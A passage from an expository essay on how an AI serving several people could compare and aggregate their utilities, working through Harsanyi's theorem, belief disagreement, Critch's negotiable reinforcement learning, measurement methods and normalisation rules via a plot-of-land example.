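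But as Sen pointed out early on, the objection has force only if we can compare Ana's and Ben's levels of utility, so an AI that accepts it must still compare people. Fairness before an outcome is known can also conflict with fairness afterwards. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one option gives Ana 3 and Ben 1 for certain, and another gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other on the toss of a coin. The second option is more equal before the toss, since each expects 2, but less equal after it.

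A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, defends the premises against anyone who wants to add a term for equality to an AI's utility function. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is what humanity would want if it were smarter and more thoughtful.) It argues that our intuitions about sharing out good things are not a reliable guide to sharing out von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The warning is fair, but Diamond's example does not depend on mistaking utility for money or goods.

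Diamond's objection is much weaker if only one person's utility function is correct. Choosing housing would then violate no claim of Ben's, because his utility function would be a hypothesis, which is not owed a fair chance.

### Utility that does not measure welfare

Sen also doubted that Harsanyi's sum had much to do with utilitarianism, and the economist John Weymark developed this criticism in a 1991 survey of their debate. Utilitarians add up welfare, but the numbers in Ana's column come from her choices between lotteries, which may reflect her attitude to risk as well as how good each outcome is for her.

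Suppose mixed use gives both Ana and Ben a level of welfare exactly halfway between those of their best and worst options. Ana enjoys gambles, so her utility for mixed use is only 4, while Ben dislikes them, so his is 7.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ana's welfare | Ben's utility | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed use | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

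If the AI adds up welfare instead of utility, mixed use gets 2.75 + 2.25k. This is the average of 5.5 for housing and 4.5k for the park, so mixed use can never beat both. The whole range of k in which the AI chose mixed use was therefore due to Ana's and Ben's attitudes to risk, and the AI could not have learned this from their choices.

Harsanyi answered that differences in these utilities do have a meaning in behaviour, since they show which gambles Ana would take. His critics object that a taste for gambling could explain the same choices. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not make utility a measure of welfare, but that further assumptions might, and that some critics wrongly conclude that utility is not a measure of welfare because it need not be one.

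The theorem still holds, since it is about preferences and not welfare. An AI whose task is to satisfy preferences can accept the weighted sum, but one that is supposed to make people better off needs to know both k and how each person's utility relates to their welfare.

### When people also disagree about facts

So far Ana and Ben have agreed on the probabilities in every lottery. Suppose they both have a claim on the plot, and somebody offers the AI a contract that depends on whether a new railway line opens. If it opens, Ana gains 20 and Ben loses 25. If it does not, Ben gains 20 and Ana loses 25. Ana thinks the line will open with probability 0.6, and Ben with probability 0.4. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the AI to sign, and under the Pareto principle it should. But if a unit counts the same for both, the total falls by 5 whether or not the line opens.

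Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the conflict is general, using conditions similar to Arrow's. Philippe Mongin proved a version closer to Harsanyi's theorem in 1995, using Leonard Savage's framework. Savage had shown that anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms acts as if she had a utility function and a probability for each event. If Ana, Ben and the chooser all meet Savage's axioms, the chooser respects the Pareto principle, and Ana and Ben agree about at least one pair of prospects, then Ana and Ben can have different utility functions only if they assign the same probability to every event.

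Mongin and Pivato sketch the proof for two possible events. The Pareto principle again makes the chooser's valuation a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. The chooser's side of the equation has two terms, one for each event:

q₁·W(x₁) + q₂·W(x₂).

The other side has four, because each person has her or his own probabilities:

a·p₁·u_Ana(x₁) + a·p₂·u_Ana(x₂) + c·r₁·u_Ben(x₁) + c·r₂·u_Ben(x₂).

The two sides must be equal for every x₁ and x₂. They can be equal if Ana and Ben have the same probabilities, which then factor out, or if they have the same utilities. Otherwise one person's terms must vanish, and the other person becomes a dictator.

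Mongin calls the agreement over the railway contract spurious unanimity. Ana and Ben both want to sign, but for opposite reasons, and at least one of them is badly informed. One remedy is for the AI to defer to people about values but not about facts, and to use its own probabilities for the railway. That restores Harsanyi's theorem, and it suits an AI that is unsure whose utility function is correct, because Ana could be right about the land and wrong about trains. The drawback is that the AI will sometimes refuse what everyone asks for.

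In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in which the chooser has to respect unanimity only about prospects that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The chooser then adds up people's utilities and averages their probabilities. But people can agree on a probability that their combined information would show to be wrong. Suppose a station will be built in the north, the centre or the south of town, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ana learns that it will not be in the south, and Ben learns that it will not be in the north. Each now gives the centre a probability of about 0.04, so the average is also about 0.04. Yet together, what they have learned implies that the station will be in the centre.

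### Shifting weight to the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, took the opposite course. He kept the Pareto principle, applied to each person's own beliefs, and asked how a machine that serves two people must then behave. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other, each judging by their own probabilities. Slightly simplified, his result is that at each step such a machine maximises

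w_Ana·P_Ana(observations)·E_Ana[u_Ana] + w_Ben·P_Ben(observations)·E_Ben[u_Ben].

P_Ana is the probability that Ana assigned in advance to what the machine has since observed, and E_Ana is an expectation according to her beliefs. The machine therefore gives more weight to the person who better predicted its observations.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and 10% sure that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from an equal split. No fixed pair of weights on their utilities produces this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is below 1/3, the robot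 gives everything to Bob, if it is above 2/3, it gives everything to Alice, and in between it cuts the cake in half. Under Critch's rule, both weights start at 1/2. If the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, the probabilities they gave to red. Alice's share of the total weight rises to 0.9, so she gets the cake.

The robot is in effect settling a bet between the two people about whose predictions are better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the result as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem. If both people have the same beliefs, their predictions are equally good, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

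The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Critch notes that one could read the weights as credences about whose utility function is correct. He calls this reading a bit unnatural because it ties a question about values to a question about facts. In the plot of land example, that tie can change what the AI chooses. Ana starts with a weight of 0.55 and Ben with 0.45, k = 1, and they disagree about the railway as before, though the railway doesn't affect what either of them wants for the land. If the line opens, Ben's weight drops to 0.35 and the AI builds housing. If it does not, his weight rises to 0.55 and the AI chooses mixed use.

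This is reasonable if Ana and Ben both own the AI and would accept the bet. If the weights are credences, it is reasonable only if people who are right about railways also tend to be right about what to do with land. The rule also doesn't determine the starting weights, and Critch points out that a machine that serves only one person is Pareto-optimal too. His result assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and he leaves open how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs to gain influence.

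### Credences about the value of an act

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that an uncertain agent should not spread its credence over moral theories at all. It should ask directly how valuable each act is. In a later paper, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, she gives the rule as

EU(x) = Σ_λ P(u(x) = λ)·λ,

where u stands for the correct value function, whatever it is, and λ runs over the values that the act x might have. Nobody has to compare two theories, because the formula mentions only one function.

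In our example, the AI would have a credence of 0.55 that mixed use is worth 4 and 0.45 that it is worth 7, which gives an expected value of 5.35, as before. The 4 and the 7 are now estimates of a single quantity, like two estimates of a distance in miles. But the AI could equally have a credence of 0.45 that mixed use is worth 14, so it needs a reason to put that credence on 7 rather than 14.

In *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, a published reply to Carr, Aboodi (2022) makes this objection using the example of a man who wonders whether he may eat fish. The man cannot decide between the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. He then finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising a function F₁, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising F₂. He can forget their theories and divide his credence between the two functions, but he has no reason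 to think that F₁ and F₂ use the same unit. Aboodi expects this problem whenever someone is uncertain because they trust different experts.

He thinks Carr's proposal can work for somebody whose own intuitions conflict. A woman he calls Inti feels that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, but suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. She rates her options under each assumption, holding fixed how bad it is for her to go without the fish she craves:

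| Option | If animal suffering is negligible | If it matters as much as human suffering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Inti has equal credence in each column, she should avoid the fish. She built both columns herself in the same unit, so she needs no exchange rate. Aboodi adds that thinking of the columns as two moral theories would make no difference, so the solution doesn't depend on avoiding theories.

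Her answer depends on what she holds fixed. If a unit in the second column were worth less than 0.4 of a unit in the first, she should eat the fish. Aboodi stipulates that her evidence supports holding the frustration fixed, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that no evidence could support this.

An AI that chooses between Ana and Ben is in the same position as the man with the blog post and the manuscript. The two columns come from different people, who each made theirs without the other's in mind. If the AI instead served one owner who was torn about what she wanted, she might be able to rate the options under both assumptions in the same unit, as Inti does.

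### Reading the rate off the AI's own choices

Stefan Riedener, whose book *Uncertain Values* (2021) takes an axiomatic approach to uncertainty about value, uses Harsanyi's theorem differently. If an uncertain agent's choices are coherent and respect whatever all its hypotheses agree on, those choices imply an exchange rate between the hypotheses. Riedener holds that how the agent chooses under uncertainty, after reasonable deliberation, determines how the hypotheses compare, and that no further fact could make the exchange rate right or wrong.

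The procedure is the one that gave Ana's mixed use a 4, applied to the AI. Suppose the AI is indifferent between housing for certain and an even chance of mixed use or a vacant plot. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45,

5.5 = 0.5 × (2.2 + 3.15k) + 0.5 × 2.7k,

so k is about 1.5, and among the three ordinary options the AI should choose mixed use. The credences still have to come from somewhere else, such as the planning letter.

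Riedener's view explains what a comparison could consist of without relying on a hidden quantity that Ana and Ben share. It also suits a person who already has firm views about some gambles and wants to extend them to harder cases. A programmer's AI, however, has no settled choices until she or its training gives it some. She can build it to act on k = 1 or on k = 1.5, and both are coherent. Unless reasonable deliberation rules out one of them, Riedener's view gives her no reason to prefer either.

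## Comparing people by evidence or by a common unit

A programmer could try to discover the exchange rate, instead of stipulating it, by measuring something about Ana and Ben besides their preferences over the plot. Economists and philosophers have proposed several things to measure since the nineteenth century. Each gives a value of k, but these values can differ.

### Imagining being someone else

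An extended preference is a preference between whole lives, including the personal characteristics of whoever lives them. For example, someone might prefer being Ana with housing to being Ben with the park. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who might turn out to be anybody, needs extended preferences.

The question is about levels, but an AI that adds utilities must compare differences. The philosophers Greaves and Lederman point out that we make both kinds of judgement. For example, Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the gap between them was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who does not.

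We can get differences from an observer by offering her lotteries. Tell her that the city will build either housing or a park, and that she will wake up as Ana with probability q and as Ben otherwise. When she imagines being Ana she takes on Ana's preferences, so she values Ana's life at a·u_Ana plus a constant. She values Ben's life at c·u_Ben plus another constant. She is indifferent between housing and the park when

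q·a·10 = (1 − q)·c·10, so k = c/a = q/(1 − q).

If she is indifferent at q = 0.6, k is 1.5 and the AI chooses mixed use. But if another observer is indifferent at 0.5, k is 1 and the AI chooses housing. If a third is indifferent at two-thirds, k is 2 and the AI chooses the park.

According to an influential argument, observers cannot disagree if we describe the lives fully enough. Suppose one observer leans towards Ana because the observer grew up in a crowded flat. We can add that upbringing, and every other cause of disagreement, to the description of the lives until nothing is left to make two observers choose differently. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) replied that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Adding a crowded flat to the lives on offer changes what the observer is choosing between, but she still has the upbringing that made her lean towards Ana.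 Broome concluded that nobody can compare people's well-being if all information about well-being has to come from preferences. He took this as a reason to reject that restriction rather than give up the comparisons.

Averaging the observers' answers would not help much, because someone would have to decide how the observers' scales compare. Greaves and Lederman also found that combining extended preferences leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how each observer ranks those two.

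### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that does not depend on anyone's imagination, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated this increase as equal for everyone.

R. Duncan Luce showed in 1956 how such a unit could appear in people's choices. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between any two cups that differ by a grain. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, she would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a bowlful. In Luce's model she prefers x to y only if

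u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is her just-noticeable difference. Experimenters usually set it at the difference that a person detects 75% of the time.

Suppose the city can divide the plot between housing and parkland in any proportion. Ana notices 20 steps between all parkland and all housing, and Ben notices 30. If a step counts the same for both, k = 30/20 = 1.5.

In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) derived this rule from a condition they call Consistency, which says that if only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. Society is then just as sensitive to a change for Ana as she is, so one of her steps counts as one social step, and so does one of Ben's. They proved that social welfare must be a sum of utilities in which each person's weight is 1/δ, at least among allocations that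 are a whole number of steps apart. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached a similar result in 1975, but his axiom allows society to take a cent from someone who does not notice and give it to someone who does. Argenziano and Gilboa thought this involved a feeling of deception.

Their rule fits many ordinary judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and a door, while another driver does not. An extra dollar's worth of bread noticeably improves life for a starving person, but hardly does for someone who spends $500 a day.

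The rule is less attractive when two people have to share a fine wine and an ordinary one. A connoisseur notices many steps between them and a beginner notices few, so the connoisseur gets the fine wine. She may have been able to develop her taste because she was already rich. Argenziano and Gilboa answer that the beginner can learn. In a two-period model, giving him some of the fine wine now can be worthwhile so that he appreciates it later. This does not help a beginner who could never learn.

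Counting noticeable steps can also give different utilities than lotteries do. Ana's choices between gambles put mixed use at 4, but she might notice ten of her 20 steps between the park and mixed use, which would put mixed use at 5. An AI that counted her steps would then replace her utility function, not just find its scale.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

The AI could also ask Ana and Ben to rate their lives from 0 to 100. Suppose Ana's rating would be 20 points higher with housing than with the park, and Ben's would be 30 points higher with the park than with housing. If a point means the same for both, k is again 1.5. But *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), an Oxford working paper, reports continuing doubts about such scales, including whether a "6 out of 10" means the same for you as for me.

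Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how differently people use a scale. They asked 3,358 people on an online work platform about their well-being, and also asked them to rate things for which everyone should give the same answer, such as the darkness of a circle. Apart from errors, the answers roughly fitted the formula

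rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (common-scale value − 60).

The common-scale value is the average rating that the whole group would give to the same thing. A person's shift raises or lowers all her ratings, and her stretch determines how far apart they are. The standard deviation of the shift was 7.87 points. About 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so one person could report an improvement as 4 points and another could report the same improvement as 16.

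The shift cancels when an AI compares differences, but the stretch changes k. If Ana's stretch is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, her 20 points and his 30 both equal 25 on the common scale. The corrected k is 1, so the AI chooses housing instead of mixed use.

This correction is hard to make for one person. Even with 18 calibration questions, the standard error of a person's stretch averaged 0.27, and demographic information explained only 14% of the variation in stretch. Benjamin and colleagues therefore thought individual corrections were unlikely to be fruitful and corrected statistics for groups instead. Removing differences in scale use and random errors cut the variance of well-being in their sample by more than half. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, doubted that the method would work as well with the two or three calibration questions that most surveys have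 room for.

An AI that worked with Ana and Ben for years could ask far more than 18 questions. Nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisted when the researchers retested people about seven weeks later, so the AI's estimates would probably stay useful for some time. But the method assumes that Ben uses numbers to rate his own satisfaction much as he does to rate circles and other test items. When Benjamin and colleagues checked their correction against people's height, it brought the ratings closer to the measurements people reported. Satisfaction has no physical measure to check against. The researchers avoid calling their corrected figures "true" well-being, because that would require further philosophical assumptions.

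### What people would pay

In the earlier example, Ana would pay £100,000 for housing and Ben £200,000 for the park, which made k equal to 2. But Ben may offer more because he is richer. Suppose Ana earns £25,000 a year and Ben earns £100,000. Her offer is four years of her income, and his is two years of his. If a year's income counts the same for both, k is 1/2, and the AI builds housing instead of the park.

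Dividing by income is reasonable if money matters less to people the more they have. But it assumes that losing a tenth of one's income is equally bad at every income, and we cannot tell whether that is true from what Ana and Ben would pay.

Economists also measure a household's welfare by its money-metric utility, the amount of money it would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is now. In 1974 Paul Samuelson called adding these amounts across people a "perversion". Caradonna and Raines give an example in which adding them changes a decision. Three households buy two goods. One has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80% of it on the first good. The government can tax either good and raise the same revenue.

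| Measure of loss | Tax on the first good | Tax on the second good | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-metric utility | 1.55 | 1.31 | On the second good |
| Share of each household's consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 | On the first good |

Taxing the second good scores better on the money measure largely because that measure gives more weight to the richer household's losses. Caradonna and Raines show that the three money-metric utilities have no common unit in their sense, even though all three use the same reference prices.

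### A unit that everyone shares

In this example, a proportional increase in consumption is what Caradonna and Raines call a virtual commodity. A virtual commodity is a family of transfers, one for each amount t. The transfer φ_t changes a social state x into another state φ_t(x), which we can think of as x plus t units of the commodity. The transfers must satisfy

φ₀(x) = x and φ_s(φ_t(x)) = φ_(s+t)(x).

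So adding zero units changes nothing, and adding t units and then s more is the same as adding t + s units at once. The commodity could be an ordinary good, such as rice, or something less tangible, such as a proportional increase in everything.

A utility function has this commodity as its unit if

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state and every feasible transfer. Each transfer of t units then raises utility by exactly t, wherever it starts. People's utilities are comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. We can define the transfers without mentioning anyone's preferences, so they can serve as the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find.

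Everyone must regard the commodity as good, and adding the same amount of it to two options must not change anyone's preference between them. Once the unit is fixed, each person's preferences determine her utility function except for an added constant. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who compares only differences in utility, treats everyone alike and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions must rank options by the unweighted sum of people's utilities. An AI that is unsure whose utility function is correct could use the same unit and weight each function by its credence that the function is correct, but it would then not treat the two functions alike.

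Ana and Ben share many possible units. Take a gamble that gives housing with probability q and the park otherwise, and let the virtual commodity move probability from this gamble to mixed use. A complete move raises Ana's utility in the table from 10q to 4 and Ben's from 10(1 − q) to 7. Both gain if q is between 0.3 and 0.4, so any q in that range gives a common unit. Treating the two gains as equal gives

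k = (4 − 10q)/(10q − 3).

| q | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | k | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Housing |
| 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Mixed use |
| 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | Park |

All three gambles give valid units, and we can produce any positive k by varying q between 0.3 and 0.4. Sometimes there is no common unit. If Ana's utility for mixed use were 3 instead of 4, her utility and Ben's would add up to 10 under every ordinary option. Anything that helped one would hurt the other, so no transfer could be good for both.

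Caradonna and Raines use the same idea to connect several well-known ways of combining preferences over lotteries. In their example the prizes are amounts of money, so everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes.

| What a transfer does | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Moves probability in any fixed direction that everyone likes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the direction |
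| Moves probability from the worst prize to the best | Relative utilitarianism, which gives every utility function the same range before adding |
| Multiplies the chances of all prizes except the worst by the same factor | The Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the worst prize |

In the last row, a transfer that doubles the chance of every prize better than the worst also doubles each person's expected gain over the worst prize. The logarithm of each gain therefore rises by the same amount, and ranking options by the sum of the logarithms is the same as ranking them by the product of the gains. The methods all add up utilities in a common unit and differ only in which unit they use. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, these units and combinations of them are the only ones possible.

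They do not claim to measure what people feel. Two people with the same preferences over everything must have the same utility function in any common unit, apart from a constant, even if the outcomes matter far more to one of them. They also accept that several units may qualify, and that choosing one requires further economic or ethical reasons. The programmer can therefore use their theory to explain what an exchange rate could mean, but she still needs a reason to prefer the gamble with q = 0.34 to the one with 0.35.

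### Evidence about similar minds

Robbins was right that no observation proves how Ana's gain compares with Ben's loss, but we accept many beliefs about other minds without proof. As Argenziano and Gilboa note, most people think that a healthy young passenger on a crowded bus should offer an elderly one her seat. We know something about ageing bodies, can see someone struggling to stand, and remember how it felt when our own legs ached. Harsanyi's similarity postulate, the assumption behind such judgements, is that people who are alike in the relevant ways will react to the same things in similar ways. We need a similar assumption to conclude that a stranger who burns her hand is in pain, so a sceptic who rejects every comparison because it depends on this assumption should doubt the stranger's pain too.

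This seems a good reply to the claim that comparisons are impossible, but it works better for large differences than for small ones. We can be confident in comparing Queen Victoria with the slave and still have no idea whether k is 1 or 1.1 for two people who disagree about a plot of land.

Evidence about feelings may also measure the wrong thing. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a summary of a sceptical paper by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, distinguishes how well off two people are from how well the world satisfies their preferences. Ana may want housing for the sake of strangers and never see it built. If the AI's task is to satisfy her preferences, measuring how she would feel does not show how much that preference should count.

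Comparisons can be useful even if they are incomplete. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, modelled them as a partial ordering of people's mental and physical states, in which only some pairs can be ranked. In 1970, Sen had proposed something similar for differences in utility. He allowed a range of exchange rates between people's utilities, and ranked one option above another if it was better at every rate in the range.

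If the evidence shows only that k is between 1.1 and 1.5, the AI should choose mixed use, because it has the highest expected utility throughout that range. If k could be between 0.8 and 1.4, the AI can rule out the park but cannot decide between housing and mixed use. A rough comparison can therefore be enough for some decisions, even if not for this one.

### Learning from noisy choices

An AI may have to learn Ana's and Ben's utilities from what they do. Many AI researchers model people as choosing better options more often, but not always. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common such model makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

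exp(β·E[U(c)]),

where β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

How often a person chooses one option over another seems to show how strong the preference is. Suppose Ana chooses housing over the park 95% of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1. In the model, β times her utility difference is the logarithm of 19, or about 2.94. Ben chooses the park 90% of the time, so β times his utility difference is the logarithm of 9, or about 2.20. If β is the same for both, k is 2.20/2.94, or about 0.75, and the AI builds housing.

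But Ben may have been in a hurry. If he chooses the park 99% of the time when he can think it over, his figure rises to about 4.60, k rises to 1.56, and the AI chooses mixed use, even though his preferences may not have changed. The AI can infer only β multiplied by the utility difference from his choices, so a strong preference with careless choices looks the same as a weak preference with careful ones. Assuming that everyone has the same β amounts to using just-noticeable differences as the unit, because a 75% chance of choosing the better option then corresponds to the same utility difference for each person. People who choose more consistently therefore count for more, even if their preferences are no stronger.

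Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more basic problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018. A person's behaviour cannot rule out that she reliably chooses what she likes least, and preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. An AI that learns from choices has to assume something about how people make mistakes before it can tell what they want, let alone how much they want it.

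### Minds unlike ours

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered what might happen if AI systems had interests of their own. They call a being that gets superhuman amounts of well-being from resources a super-beneficiary. They distinguish this from a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests might count for more even if they were no stronger than ours.

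Some of the routes to super-beneficiaries in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* do not depend on comparing how strongly two minds feel. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain could live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. If it were otherwise like a human mind, we could compare the amount of life each gets from a year's resources. Digital minds could also be cheap to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that counting copies confuses one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so together. We can learn about k only from claims about a single mind.

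Shulman and Bostrom point out that superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because a utility function has no fixed scale. Multiplying all of a digital mind's utilities by a million would not turn it into a utility monster.

Measurements that work tolerably for people can give absurd results for a computer program. Suppose a program that compares stored numbers can distinguish a million steps between its best and worst outcomes, while Ana notices 20 between hers. If every step counts the same, the program's preference counts 50,000 times as much as Ana's. Suppose the AI then moves 0.01 of its credence from Ana to this program, which gives the vacant plot 10 and every other option 0. With k = 1 for Ben, the AI leaves the plot vacant whenever one of the program's units counts for more than 27 of Ana's. Ratings are no better, since a programmer can make a system report 100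 out of 100 whatever happens.

The similarity postulate is also less plausible for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances as much. All humans share this history, which is some reason to expect their feelings to have similar ranges. An engineered mind need not share it, and could perhaps have pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

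One way to prevent any mind from dominating is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, using only their structure. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a psychologically complex mind. Such a rule also ignores the emotions we use to judge how strongly people want things. And because it gives powerful agents no more weight than weak ones, the powerful may refuse to cooperate. Weighting preferences by bargaining power could solve that last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes dangerously close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable.

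## Putting every utility function on the same scale by rule

If evidence does not settle the exchange rate, a programmer can still fix it by rule. She measures how far apart the values of each utility function lie, divides the function by that spread, and adds the results using the AI's credences as weights. This procedure is called normalisation. For the plot of land,

total(x) = 0.55·u_Ana(x)/spread(u_Ana) + 0.45·u_Ben(x)/spread(u_Ben).

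There are several ways to measure the spread over n options:

- Range rule: spread(u) = max(u) − min(u).
- Variance rule: spread(u) = √( (1/n)·Σ_x [u(x) − mean(u)]² ), the standard deviation.
- Maximum-minus-mean rule: spread(u) = max(u) − mean(u).

Multiplying every total by Ana's spread leaves the order of the options the same and gives the earlier mixture, with

k = spread(u_Ana)/spread(u_Ben).

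Each rule calculates k from the two columns. The result no longer depends on the scale someone used to write them, because doubling all of Ben's numbers also doubles his spread. Under the range rule, each person's loudness equals the AI's credence in that person's utility function. If someone is indifferent between all the options, her spread is zero and the AI can leave her out.

### The plot of land under three rules

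| Rule | Three ordinary options | With the vacant plot | With the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | k = 1, housing | k = 1, housing | k = 2, park |
| Variance | k = 0.98, housing | k = 1.13, mixed use | k = 1.91, park |
| Maximum minus mean | k = 1.23, mixed use | k = 1.53, mixed use | k = 1.8, park |

With the three ordinary options, the range and variance rules both choose housing, but the maximum-minus-mean rule chooses mixed use. It gives Ben's units more weight because his best option is 4.33 above his average, while Ana's is 5.33 above hers.

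If the vacant plot is added as an option, Ben's standard deviation falls from 4.19 to 3.63, because he rates the plot at 6, close to his average. Ana's hardly changes, from 4.11 to 4.09. Under the variance rule, mixed use then scores 1.405 and housing 1.344, so the AI switches to mixed use. The range rule still chooses housing, because the vacant plot is nobody's best option and does not extend anyone's range.

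The warehouse does extend Ana's range, from 10 to 20. On her normalised scale, housing is now 1, mixed use 0.7 and the park 0.5. The range rule gives the park 0.725, mixed use 0.70 and housing 0.55. Ana loses the housing because she hates a warehouse that the AI was never going to build, so she has a reason to hide her dislike of it.

A method is menu-dependent if its choice between two options changes when somebody adds or removes a third option that it does not choose. All three rules are menu-dependent, and even adding a duplicate option can change the choice under the maximum-minus-mean rule. Listing the park twice, with a north gate and with a south gate, raises k from 1.23 to 2, and the AI makes the park. Listing the housing twice instead, in two colours of brick, lowers k to 0.70, and the AI builds housing.

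### One person, one vote

Hibbard (2014) proposed something close to the range rule for an AI that would serve everyone. One system first learns a model of the world, including the people in it, without acting. A second system then acts. To evaluate a possible future, it shows that future to a simulation of each person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. The AI's utility for the future is the average of these ratings. The simulated people have their current values, not the ones they would have in that future, so the AI gains nothing by making people easier to please.

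Hibbard conceded that there is no rigorous basis for adding up people's values. But he thought a powerful AI that could not combine them would make one person a dictator. He compared giving everyone the same minimum and maximum, 0 and 1, to "one person, one vote", and thought it was a fair way to settle disagreements.

Unlike the range rule, his limits don't require anyone to use the whole scale. Suppose Ana puts housing at 1 and the park at 0, while Ben puts the park at 0.7 and housing at 0.4. If the AI averages these answers, it acts as if k were 0.3, and Ben has less influence than Ana because his two answers are closer together. The range rule would stretch his answers to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism requires.

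Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the range rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly changed Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose Ana's utility for mixed use rose from 4 to 5. She would still prefer housing to mixed use, and Ben would still prefer mixed use to housing, so under Arrow's condition the combined ranking of the two options could not change. Under the range rule, however, mixed use would rise from 0.535 to 0.59 and overtake housing at 0.55.

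Dhillon and Mertens allow this because they dropped Arrow's requirement that the social ranking ignore how strongly people prefer things. The abstract on their journal's website begins with a quotation explaining why this requirement must be dropped. If preferences are our only evidence, we can tell how strongly Ana prefers housing to mixed use only by comparing both with something else, such as the park. With this change, they proved that only the range rule satisfies their conditions.

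Other economists start from Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the weights open. Karni and Weymark (2024) add an impartiality axiom for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, look at a planner's trade-offs. Suppose the planner can shift probability from Ben's worst outcome to his best only by shifting some of Ana's from her best to her worst. The rate at which the planner would accept this trade reveals the weights. Only the range rule satisfies Börgers and Choo's three axioms for such rates, and under that rule the rate is always one for one.

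These results show that a supporter of the range rule has to believe that two people's preferences are equally strong when they cover the same share of the distance between each person's best and worst outcomes. Impartiality between equally strong preferences leads to the range rule only under this assumption. Someone who measured strength in standard deviations could also accept impartiality but would arrive at the variance rule.

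### Variance as equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for the variance rule in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). They start from a principle of equal say, which holds that hypotheses with equal credence should have equal influence over what an agent does. They write mainly about moral theories, and they worry that a theory with enormous stakes will determine what an agent does even when she has little credence in it. For example, someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but have a little credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories give a life the same value, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

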